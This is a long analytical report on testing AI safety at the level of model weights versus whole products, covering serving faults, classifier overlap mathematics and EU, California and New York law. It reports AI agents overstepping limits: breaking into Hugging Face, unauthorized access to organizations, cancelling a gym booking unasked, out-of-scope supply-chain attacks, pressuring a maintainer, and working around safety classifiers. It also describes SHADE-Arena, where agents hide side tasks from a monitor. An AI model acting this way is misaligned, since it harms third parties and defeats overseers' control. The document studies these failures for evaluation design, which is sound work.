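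The third was a bug in the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. To save time, the serving software uses an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. The bug sometimes made this method return the wrong tokens, even though the model had scored them correctly. This affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports did not point to one cause. On September 12, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), recorded that the company had found the causes and that one fault had also affected Opus 3. The full explanation came on September 17, about six weeks after the first complaints.

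The identifiers never changed. Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, a documentation page from the same year, states that models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms. The weights were identical throughout August, but a customer on one platform could still get worse answers than a customer on another.

### The Claude Code faults of 2026

Anthropic published another post-mortem in April 2026, this time about Claude Code. The model and the systems serving it were sound, but Anthropic had made three changes to the product around them.

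| Change to Claude Code | Started | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| System prompt limits on the length of answers | April 16 | April 20 |

Anthropic lowered the effort because some users faced very long waits. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, results were only slightly worse on most tasks in internal tests, but users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it deleted reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

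The prompt edit would be tiny by the word count that Patsakis and colleagues use. It included an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to 25 words or less" and a 100-word limit on final answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran broader tests of the prompt's separate parts and found a 3 percent drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (InfoQ, 2026).

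Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and neither Anthropic's internal use of the product nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic controls every layer of the product and still needed more than a month to find the cause, so customers had little chance of finding it themselves.

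Claude Code has a version number, and release 2.1.116 contained the last of the fixes. A record that paired this number with the prompt and the default effort would have shown three changes to the product. The API was unaffected, so developers who used the same models through their own software saw no such decline.

### What a change in outputs can show

An outside user can sometimes narrow down where a change happened, but only by controlling some layers and comparing routes. The table applies when the user repeats the same questions many times with explicit settings.

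| Observation | Reasonable inference | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A pinned snapshot on the API shifts | Something around the weights changed, if the provider keeps its promise | Whether it was a classifier, the router or the serving software |
| An alias shifts | The provider may have moved it to a new snapshot | Whether other layers changed too |
| An app shifts but the API snapshot behind it does not | The cause is probably in the app's prompt, harness, routing or defaults | Which of these changed |
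| One cloud platform shifts but another does not | The serving software on that platform probably changed | Whether it was a fault or a planned update |

A single odd answer shows almost nothing, because sampling alone can produce it, as the repeated runs in the ChatGPT audit showed.

Detecting a small decline in a model's accuracy takes a large test. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of a user's test questions correctly and a change reduces this to 77 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, the user needs about 2,900 separate questions before the change and as many after it. Asking the same questions both times reduces the number needed, but a developer who tests with 50 favorite prompts still won't reliably notice a three-point drop.

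*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide by employees of the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends testing continuously and watching for trends. It warns that a provider may quietly update the underlying model. That warning applies to an alias or a chat app, but when results change on a pinned snapshot, the first causes to check are chance and the serving layers.

Even a large, repeatable change in a model's behavior may not be a loss of ability. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

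The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March snapshot almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June snapshot almost always answered that it was not. Neither was good at the task, so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer. The study also reported that far less of the June snapshot's code ran as written, but that was largely because it wrapped the code in formatting marks, which the test did not remove. These changes would have broken some customers' software, but they were not evidence that the model had become less capable.

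Users also can't infer a provider's motives from a model's outputs. In its 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). The technical detail about the three faults makes the denial believable, though outsiders can't check it. In March 2026, Anthropic deliberately reduced Claude Code's default effort to shorten waiting times. That doesn't contradict the denial, which was about load, but a user who noticed worse code could not have told whether the cause was a deliberate trade-off or a bug.

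## Should safety be assessed for the weights, the whole system, or both?

The weights are the part of an AI product that changes least after launch, so a safety test of the weights stays valid longest. But customers use the weights only through a system, and the rest of that system can change without notice. Whether a developer should test the weights or the system depends on what it wants to claim. Some claims require testing both, and good results from separate tests are not enough to support them.

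### The case for testing the weights

The weights limit what any product built on them can do. A classifier can stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, but it can't make the model more capable. Tools and a good harness can raise performance a great deal, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, so in practice the limit is what the weights can do with the best tools and harness anyone gives them.

Testers remove a model's safeguards to find the limit of what it can do. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, won administrative control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.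 Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. If the classifiers in the public products block most of this work, as OpenAI intends, a test of those products would have shown little difference between Sol and Astra.

Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them from a developer that publishes them, can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account bans. They can also train it to stop refusing requests. For this risk, testing what the weights can do is more useful than testing what they refuse, and a helpful-only variant is a better substitute for stolen weights than the finished model.

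One set of weights can serve many products. According to Anthropic's system card, the weights behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also power Claude Security, a code vulnerability scanner available to every Claude Enterprise customer. A single capability test covers all three products, but the safeguards on each need their own test. Capability results also remain valid when the safeguards change. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5's weights still applied after it replaced the model's cyber classifier in July 2026, although its tests of the old classifier were out of date.

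Assessing safety only once the product is finished is too late for harm that occurs earlier. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, review such incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations during other evaluations.

Anthropic's risk assessment also begins with the weights. The company judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It then released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Testing the weights can show which safeguards a product needs, but it can't show whether those safeguards work.

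It doesn't reliably find the limit either. AISI stressed that its December results show the least the models can do, since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve them. A model's failure on such a test is therefore only provisional reassurance. The December result also had an error in the other direction, because a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The result is a lower limit for an attacker who is already inside the network, and is weaker evidence about one who has to get in.

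### The case for testing the system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions make no sense until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that urges the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails.

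Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology and disinformation. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask general laboratory questions. A propagandist could request accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing afterwards. A model that has to decide without this context will assist some harmful projects and refuse many harmless ones. They therefore want most defenses outside the model, such as email scanners. They also favor reviewing whole accounts, because an analyst who sees hundreds of requests from one customer has more context than a model given only one.

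They limit the claim mostly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They still see some use in testing models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also creates a problem for system tests. A classifier that reads a request for an email can't see the page the email links to any more than the model can. Anthropic's launch classifiers for Fable 5 sat outside the model, yet they flagged most requests in biology and chemistry, the kind of overblocking that Narayanan and Kapoor expected from refusals inside the model. Moving the filter doesn't help much unless the system also has more information, such as who the customer is or what else the account has asked. Anthropic's program for verifying life scientists supplies some of that information. Most published system tests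 leave out identity checks and account monitoring, the defenses that this argument favors most.

O'Keefe (2024) replied that May in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He accepted many of their points but not the blanket statement, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes careful judgment.

The incidents of 2026 strengthen his reply. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, an older Claude model kept going after recognizing that its target was probably a real organization. In another, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. The comparison is weak evidence because these were separate incidents, but it suggests that part of the difference lay in the models, since both had the context they needed. An agent that reads files and explores a network often knows much more about its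 situation than a chat model asked to write an email. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse by people, so such cases show the limits of their claim more than an error in it.

They also see a use for safeguards-off tests, because they want testers to give early warning when AI systems become able to automate a complex cyberattack, so that others can prepare. AISI's December test serves much the same purpose. Unlike some developers, they don't think a model could count as safe by passing such a test.

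The best evidence for testing whole systems comes from accidents. Lu and Bengio recount an Australian case, first reported by ABC News, in which a man asked an AI agent running on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the gym's booking software did not check who was canceling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. The man had not asked for that and told the agent to reverse it, but it could not restore the reservation. The model made a bad decision, the agent software let it act without confirmation, and the gym's software accepted the request. Presumably nobody had tested the three together.

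Lu and Bengio sort the failures behind this case and the three sets of evaluation incidents into ten types. They place two primarily in the model, five in the system and three in both. The count doesn't measure how often each type occurs, and Lu and Bengio warn that the level they assign is a failure's main location, not its only cause. Still, the list includes weak passwords, missing permission checks and slow monitoring, which training a better model would not fix.

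Even a test of the complete product leaves out the people who use it. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) point out that a test can show that an AI system gives false information but not whether users believe it. Their work at Google DeepMind focused on core models, and the company's product teams later added classifiers and further tests. In *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 250 tools and resources for developers and concluded that the field needed more ways to evaluate systems in the settings where people use them.

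### Why two error rates are not enough

Suppose a developer tests its model and its classifier separately, using the same set of harmful requests. The model complies with a share *c* of them, and the classifier misses a share *m*. If the classifier simply blocks what it catches, harm gets through only when both failures happen on the same request. The two shares do not determine how often that is. They only set limits:

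max(0, *c* + *m* − 1) ≤ harm that gets through ≤ min(*c*, *m*).

The upper limit holds because the overlap between two groups can't be larger than the smaller group. The lower limit is zero unless *c* and *m* add up to more than 100 percent, in which case the groups must overlap by at least the excess.

In an invented example of 10,000 harmful requests, the model complies with 500 (*c* = 5 percent) and the classifier misses 400 (*m* = 4 percent).

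| How the failures overlap | Requests that get through | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier catches every request the model complies with | 0 | 0% |
| The failures are independent | 20 | 0.2% |
| The model complies with every request the classifier misses | 400 | 4% |

Multiplying 5 percent by 4 percent to get 0.2 percent is correct only if the failures are independent, and often they won't be. An unusual wording or a less common language may cause both the model and the classifier to fail, especially if one company trained both on similar examples. Attackers also look for requests that get past both. The overlap can also be smaller than independence implies, for example if the developer trained the classifier on the model's known failures.

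The developer needs to know the classifier's miss rate on the requests the model complies with. In the example, the overall miss rate of 4 percent is consistent with a rate anywhere from 0 to 80 percent (400 of 500) on those requests. The developer can measure the rate by running the 500 requests, with the model's answers, through the classifier.

The overlap matters even more if people can try repeatedly. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same mix of requests, someone would need about 350 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once at a success rate of 0.2 percent, but only 17 at 4 percent. Account bans are one way to prevent that many attempts.

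Anthropic's SHADE-Arena test directly measures the joint failure of an agent and its monitor. Anthropic instructs the agent to complete a long task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of the monitor, a second model that reads along. The score is the share of runs in which the agent completes the side task and the monitor's suspicion stays below a threshold. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16 to 17 percent of runs when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25 percent when it could not. Anthropic had searched for the prompts that produced the highest scores, so these figures describe a bad case, not ordinary use. They also show that a monitor's miss rate depends on which model it is watching and how much it can see.

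The model may also act on the safeguard itself, whereas multiplying error rates assumes that the layers don't affect each other. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task.

A fallback adds another way for harmful answers to get through. In the example, the classifier catches 9,600 requests. If a second model answers them and complies with 1 percent, it gives 96 harmful answers, nearly five times the 20 that slip through under independence. The total of 116 is still far below the 500 harmful answers the first model would give without a classifier. Using the classifier and fallback is worse than using the first model alone only if the second model complies with more of the flagged requests than the first would have.

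### What the fallback audit measured

Anthropic's audit found a slight loss of alignment in Fable 5.1, which is a mild version of that problem, and Anthropic had seen the same with Opus 5. But Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Fable 5.1 on disallowed cyberattacks, because it ran without the cyber classifiers. So which of the two products ranks as safer depends on the measure.

Anthropic argues that the decline is not very worrying because the fallback models, though more willing to help with misuse, are less capable, so their help is less useful to an attacker. It also argues that at scores this low, the audit mostly measures willingness to give slight help and is a poor measure of how severe the help is. This is plausible, but the audit can't confirm it. A reader would also need capability tests of the fallback models, which have different weights.

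Anthropic's audit of "the full system" also used a smaller set of scenarios, all of them conversations in which the investigating model made up the results of any tools. The main audit gave the model real tools on isolated computers, where an agent can delete files or look for a way out. In the full-system audit, the investigating model could also write its own system prompts, so the audit did not test the claude.ai prompt that had such a large effect on harmful requests. The audit is good evidence about classifiers and fallback in conversation, but much weaker evidence about Fable 5.1 as an agent.

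### What AISI's Astra test says about the public product

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested in a simulation whether the model would attack anything outside the defined scope of a security test, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by compromising software the target relies on, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local parts were in scope.

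This is good evidence that, in these scenarios and without classifiers, Astra exceeds its instructions more often than its predecessors. The 29.2 percent is only *c* in the formula, the rate without classifiers, and AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behavior. Without the classifiers' miss rate on the same runs, the public product's rate in these scenarios could be anywhere from 0 to 29.2 percent. Ordinary customers also seldom give an agent a task like this one, so the result does not mean that their agents exceed instructions in 29 percent of sessions.

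AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may behave differently when it notices signs that its environment isn't real, which could bias the results in either direction. AISI's review of the transcripts and of earlier incidents suggests that Astra could attempt the same behavior outside a simulation.

The 29.2 percent result also depends on the test harness, so it doesn't measure the weights alone. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. In a product where a person answers such requests, or where the agent has to wait until someone does, Astra's habit of asking could be a safeguard.

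This may help explain why OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion. In its safety overview, OpenAI says Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both findings can be true, because a model may respect a boundary in one setup and cross it in another. A customer therefore needs a test that resembles her own use, including her agent's permissions and whoever answers its questions, rather than a general comparison of the weights.

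### How testers choose

AISI switches off classifiers to find the most a model can do. In its report on an earlier incident, AISI calls this common practice in frontier evaluations and says the test conditions do not reflect how the public gets these models. OpenAI also says the classifiers were missing from that evaluation because AISI wanted to measure "underlying capability".

In the earlier evaluation, AISI had also given the agents live internet access so they could download tools and work more like human attackers. One agent targeted a real public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept harmful code. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 such events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. A test without safeguards is itself a system that can do harm, and it may need stricter containment than the public product. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra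 solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI published an update on the security of its evaluations on October 1, 2026, and ran the December test with the internet off.

For the December test, AISI listed the barriers that an attacker would still face outside the laboratory, including the provider's safeguards and monitoring, the need to get into the network first, and security staff who might notice and respond. Zero Energy had no security staff. A test of OpenAI's complete product would cover the provider's safeguards and monitoring but not the other barriers, which belong to the organization under attack.

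OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities that testing the weights alone would not have found. In some circumstances, they could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but changed its view after examining how the software and the AI agent behaved together. Its demonstration of the attack worked about half the time.

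In January 2026, CAISI also released draft guidelines for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Encarnación and colleagues cite the draft as a reason to look harder at what benchmarks assume, because most of them run through an API, ask each question once and mainly report accuracy. A benchmark run that way can support a claim about the model, but a claim about a chat app needs a test through the app.

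Developers can also give outside evaluators more than one version of a model. Anthropic says it lets them test its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. This helps separate what a model can do from what it refuses to do, but both versions are models, not products.

### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | What to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out a serious cyberattack | Weights, with safeguards off and a strong harness | Classifiers would hide the capability |
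| Theft or publication of the weights would do little harm | Weights, including a helpful-only variant | The new holder doesn't need the developer's safeguards |
| The product rarely refuses harmless requests | System | The model, the prompt and the classifiers can each cause a refusal |
| An attacker can't take over a customer's session | System | The flaw may lie in ordinary software |
| Harmful help rarely reaches users | Both, on the same requests | The separate error rates don't show how the failures overlap |
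| The product is as well aligned as the model | Both, in the same scenarios | A fallback model may behave differently |
| The agent stays within its authorized scope | Both, with realistic permissions | The result depends on the model's judgment and on what the system lets it do |

Claims in the first row are easier to prove than to disprove, because one successful run shows that a model can do something, while any number of failures may only mean that the harness was poor.

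For claims that need both tests, the developer should run the same requests with safeguards off and on, and keep the result for each request as well as the totals. The model's answers stay usable as long as the weights, the prompt and the settings stay the same, so after changing a classifier the developer can run the stored answers through the new version without repeating the whole test. For a new fallback model, the developer has to collect new answers only to the requests that reach it.

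A developer that has tested the two layers only separately can still defensibly report the smaller of the two error rates as an upper limit on the combined rate, if it used the same mix of requests for both tests and the classifier blocks what it catches. In the illustration, that limit is 4 percent, twenty times the figure from multiplying the two rates.

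## Which unit do laws and company safety policies cover, and what change requires a new assessment?

Laws and companies' published policies determine what a developer must test and which later changes require new tests. The European Union regulates models and some systems separately. California and New York regulate models, although their definition of "model" describes a system. Company policies mostly call for a new assessment when a model becomes more capable. For an ordinary chat assistant, none of these rules clearly requires a new assessment when the provider rewrites the system prompt or adjusts the router, and only some of them apply to a weakened classifier.

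### Two sets of duties in the European Union

The AI Act places one set of duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. These providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The act places stricter duties on providers of the most advanced models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

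The duties for systems depend mainly on what people use them for. High-risk uses include hiring, education and medical devices. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the act's requirements. A general chat assistant isn't high-risk by default, and its provider mainly has transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

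Under Recital 97, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction, a model is not a system on its own. When a company makes both, its duties for the model continue to apply in addition to those for the system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) repeat this rule. OpenAI therefore has duties for the models inside ChatGPT and, separately, any duties that apply to ChatGPT as a system.

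A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its advanced capabilities, but the Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as a reason. If the weights behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 meet the test for systemic risk, both products contain a model with systemic risk, however strict Fable 5's classifiers are. The classifiers do count toward the provider's duty to reduce that risk.

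The act applies in stages. The first three dates below come from the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The last two come from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed the high-risk rules and entered into force on July 27, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for newly released general-purpose models |
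| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

### When a changed model is still the same model

The Commission's guidelines interpret "model" broadly. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training on a mass of data. Any further development by the same provider, before or after launch, is part of the same model. On this reading, the retrained version of GPT-4o that flattered its users in April 2025 was the same model as the one it replaced. Two numbered versions that a company builds on one pre-training run are also legally the same model, despite their different commercial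 names.

The provider must keep the documentation current. For a model with systemic risk, it must also assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Changing or keeping the version number doesn't by itself change the provider's duties.

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵, which is twice the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model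 with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be this large.

Writing a system prompt or setting up a router uses no training compute, and training a separate classifier doesn't modify the chat model. A company that builds a product around someone else's weights therefore doesn't become the model's provider under this test, even if its prompt changes the model's behavior as much as the claude.ai prompt changed Fable 5.1's.

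Compute is easy to count, but the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capabilities. A short fine-tuning run that weakens a model's refusals could significantly change its systemic risk while using far less than a third of the original compute. The one-third test in the guidelines is only indicative, so the company or person who did this could still be treated as a provider. The Commission's FAQ is firmer, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. Neither text is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

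### Updating the model report

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Under its safety chapter, signatories assess the model before release and send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. Companies update this report as risks evolve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

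The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But signatories recognize that they should also consider the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, because these can affect how well safeguards work.

Signatories commit to running quick evaluations after release at trigger points they choose themselves, such as a certain amount of training compute, a change in who can use the model, or new "affordances" (roughly, what the model can do in its environment, for example by using tools). Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Examples include new capabilities gained from further training or added tools, and material changes in the systems that use the model. If the provider makes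 the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, signatories also generally update the report every six months.

Separately, a signatory must reassess its whole safety framework when safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective", and otherwise once a year. This is the clearest provision on weakened safeguards in any of the laws discussed here or the guidance on them. A provider that sharply lowered the sensitivity of its biological weapons classifier would probably have to reassess its framework, even if the model's weights had not changed. But the signatory initially decides what counts as "material", and the provision sets no numerical threshold.

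In July 2026, Anthropic added a stricter cyber classifier to Fable 5. Programmers noticed the difference, but the change strengthened the case for accepting the model's risks, so it would hardly be grounds for a new report. A rewritten system prompt would matter only if the provider's risk assessment had relied on the old one. Routers are harder to classify because the duties apply to each model, and a router changes how much work each model gets.

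Signatories must give every update of the safety framework a version number, a date and a changelog. As a result, outsiders will often find it easier to trace the history of a company's policy than that of the classifiers that carry it out.

### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

For high-risk AI, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when the system as a whole is substantially modified. A modification is substantial if it happens after release, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If a different company makes the modification, that company becomes the provider.

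*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's human resources department then uses the system to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds an analysis of candidates' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. He finds smaller changes harder to classify. He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose series on these rules received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

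| Change to the hiring system | Why the answer is uncertain |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for all advertised jobs | More people are subject to it, but the data and functions are the same |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | This is routine, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the ranking criteria's relative importance and lowers the shortlist cut-off | The risks may shift although the code and training data stay the same |
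| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy changes a lot, but the initial assessment may have anticipated updates |

Lowering the shortlist cut-off is much like changing a classifier's threshold, so under the high-risk rules a configuration change can in principle require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same. Whether it does depends largely on the original assessment. If the provider tested a range of cut-offs and planned for changes within it, customers can adjust the setting freely within that range. If the provider tested only one, a new cut-off may count as a substantial modification. Schnurr points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment.

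His second example concerns a hospital that connects high-risk systems from several vendors. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and others use its score to suggest doses of anesthetic and to decide when to alert the ward staff. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on more recent patients, under a change plan declared in advance, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. The scores now have a different distribution from the one on which the other vendors validated their systems, so the alerts may get worse even though the alert system has not changed. None of the systems has individually undergone a substantial modification, but the combination carries different risks.

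Most chat products have no initial conformity assessment, and Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems therefore lack the baseline that the modification rules depend on. The shop owner's chat assistant, for example, has no assessed purpose to compare a new system prompt against. A company that builds a tool for ranking applicants on top of a chat system becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose, even if it leaves the chat system unchanged. It is less clear what happens when HR staff use a general assistant to summarize résumés or compare candidates. Agents pose a further problem because they may take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned.

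Schnurr wrote in June 2026, when the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a "frontier model" with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the European presumption. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications.

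*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is almost the OECD's definition of an AI system. That wording alone could include a system prompt, a classifier and a router. But a frontier model must also be a foundation model, trained on a broad data set, and must cross a threshold of training compute. The act separately defines a "model weight" as a number adjusted in training. These provisions fit a trained network much better than a whole product, so the narrower reading is more natural, though a company or regulator could still argue for the broader one.

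Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a frontier model, and another for any "substantially modified version" of it. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can publish all this in a system card or model card.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead publish a frontier AI framework that includes its criteria for deciding when a model has changed enough to require a report. One company could count the removal of a classifier, while another could count only further training. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports but do not need a framework, so the public may never learn their criteria.

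Legislators already had broader wording in an earlier California law on training data, Assembly Bill 2013 of 2024. It refers to a "generative artificial intelligence system or service" and to substantial modifications of it, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. It defines such a modification as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, so a large enough change to a router or a prompt could well count. SB 53 lacks this definition. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, but "substantially modified" isn't among the terms to be reviewed.

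A large developer that weakens its safeguards may break the law even if it doesn't owe a new report. It must comply with its own framework, which has to describe how it applies mitigations, and it may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose it states publicly that a classifier blocks requests about biological weapons, then later switches the classifier off without telling anyone. Its framework may forbid this, and repeating the claim would be hard to defend. The original statement might be exempt, because it was true when the company made it and the act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

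New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definitions of a model and a frontier model almost word for word, and it also repeats California's trigger for a new report. New York therefore has the same gap around "substantially modified".

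New York developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years, or earlier if the reported information changes materially. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact persons, so changing a classifier would not require a renewal unless the supervising office asks for more information. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and also apply when a large developer fails to follow its own framework.

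Neither act was written for companies that only build products on other people's models. In New York, they are not frontier developers even if they use the model through an API, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Such a company could give the model a new prompt and remove every optional filter without having to file a report with the state.

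### What triggers reassessment in company policies

Because California and New York let developers set their own criteria, company policies now have legal weight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy long tied reassessment to capability. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable than the last one assessed. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods. The policy also required an assessment after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out the model's abilities. With version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic moved to regular Risk Reports every three to six months, with an additional discussion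 when it releases a significantly more capable model. A weakened classifier should therefore appear in the next Risk Report, but any additional discussion before then depends on the model's capability.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to covering the system. The April 2025 edition applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. Its examples include a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune it or adding major features, if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. This wording probably also covers removing a classifier that a safeguards report relied on, since the report would no longer fit the product, though OpenAI doesn't list that as an example.

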